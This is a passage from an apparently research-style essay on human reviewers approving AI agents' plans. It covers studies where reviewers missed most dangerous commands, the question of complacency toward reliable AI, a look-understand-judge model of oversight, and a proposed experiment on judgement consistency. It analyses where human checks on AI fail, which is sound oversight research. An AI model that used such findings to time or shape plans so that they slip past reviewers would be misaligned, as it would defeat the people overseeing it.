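None of these studies varied how reliable the AI was, so none tested the prediction directly. The testers may have become tired or bored without drawing any conclusion about the agent. A proper test would give two groups the same number of prompts, with one bad command in every ten prompts for one group and one in every hundred for the other. Complacency that develops during a session cannot explain why people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Perhaps they had already learned from other software to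 click through prompts.

Even if the prediction is right, a more reliable AI isn't necessarily more dangerous overall. Suppose the share of bad plans falls from 1% to 0.1%, while the reviewer's miss rate rises from 83% to 95%. Of every 10,000 proposed plans, the reviewer would then approve about 10 bad ones instead of 83. Even a reviewer who missed every bad plan would approve only 10. The danger could still grow if people respond to a good record by giving the AI larger decisions, or drop other safeguards because a person is supposed to be checking.

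### When people understand and still disagree

In most of these studies, the researchers decided beforehand what reviewers should catch, such as a dangerous command, a broken rule or a fault in code. A reviewer who noticed and understood the problem had little left to decide. But the hospital director can understand from the forecast that three more patients a year will die and still not know whether to approve the plan.

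Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closest to observing this kind of judgement. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's ticket prices varied by day and wanted to use different ones, such as the average or the weekend price. One of them also asked the agent to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that it had found only five of six, and decided that five was probably good enough. Several participants changed what they wanted after seeing partial or complete results, much like the practitioners whose grading criteria drifted as they worked.

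These examples involve small decisions, and nobody asked the same person to judge the same result twice. None of the studies isolates inconsistent judgement about large, unfamiliar outcomes. Their miss rates cannot fill that gap, because a reviewer has to get through three stages to stop a bad plan:

chance of stopping it = L × U × J.

Here L is the chance that the reviewer looks properly, U is the chance that a reviewer who looks understands the problem, and J is the chance that one who understands it rejects the plan. In an invented example where L is 0.9, U is 0.8 and J is 0.9, the reviewer stops about 65% of bad plans. Perfect attention and understanding would raise this only to 90%. Nobody has measured J for plans as large as the hospital's.

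To measure how consistently reviewers judge plans, researchers could question them about an accurate forecast of a plan's outcomes until they answered everything correctly, then ask for a verdict. The questions would largely rule out failures to look or understand. Some weeks later, researchers could show them the same plan, with the same facts reordered and reworded, and repeat the questions before asking for another verdict. If reviewers still understood the plan but changed their verdicts, the inconsistency would come from their judgement.
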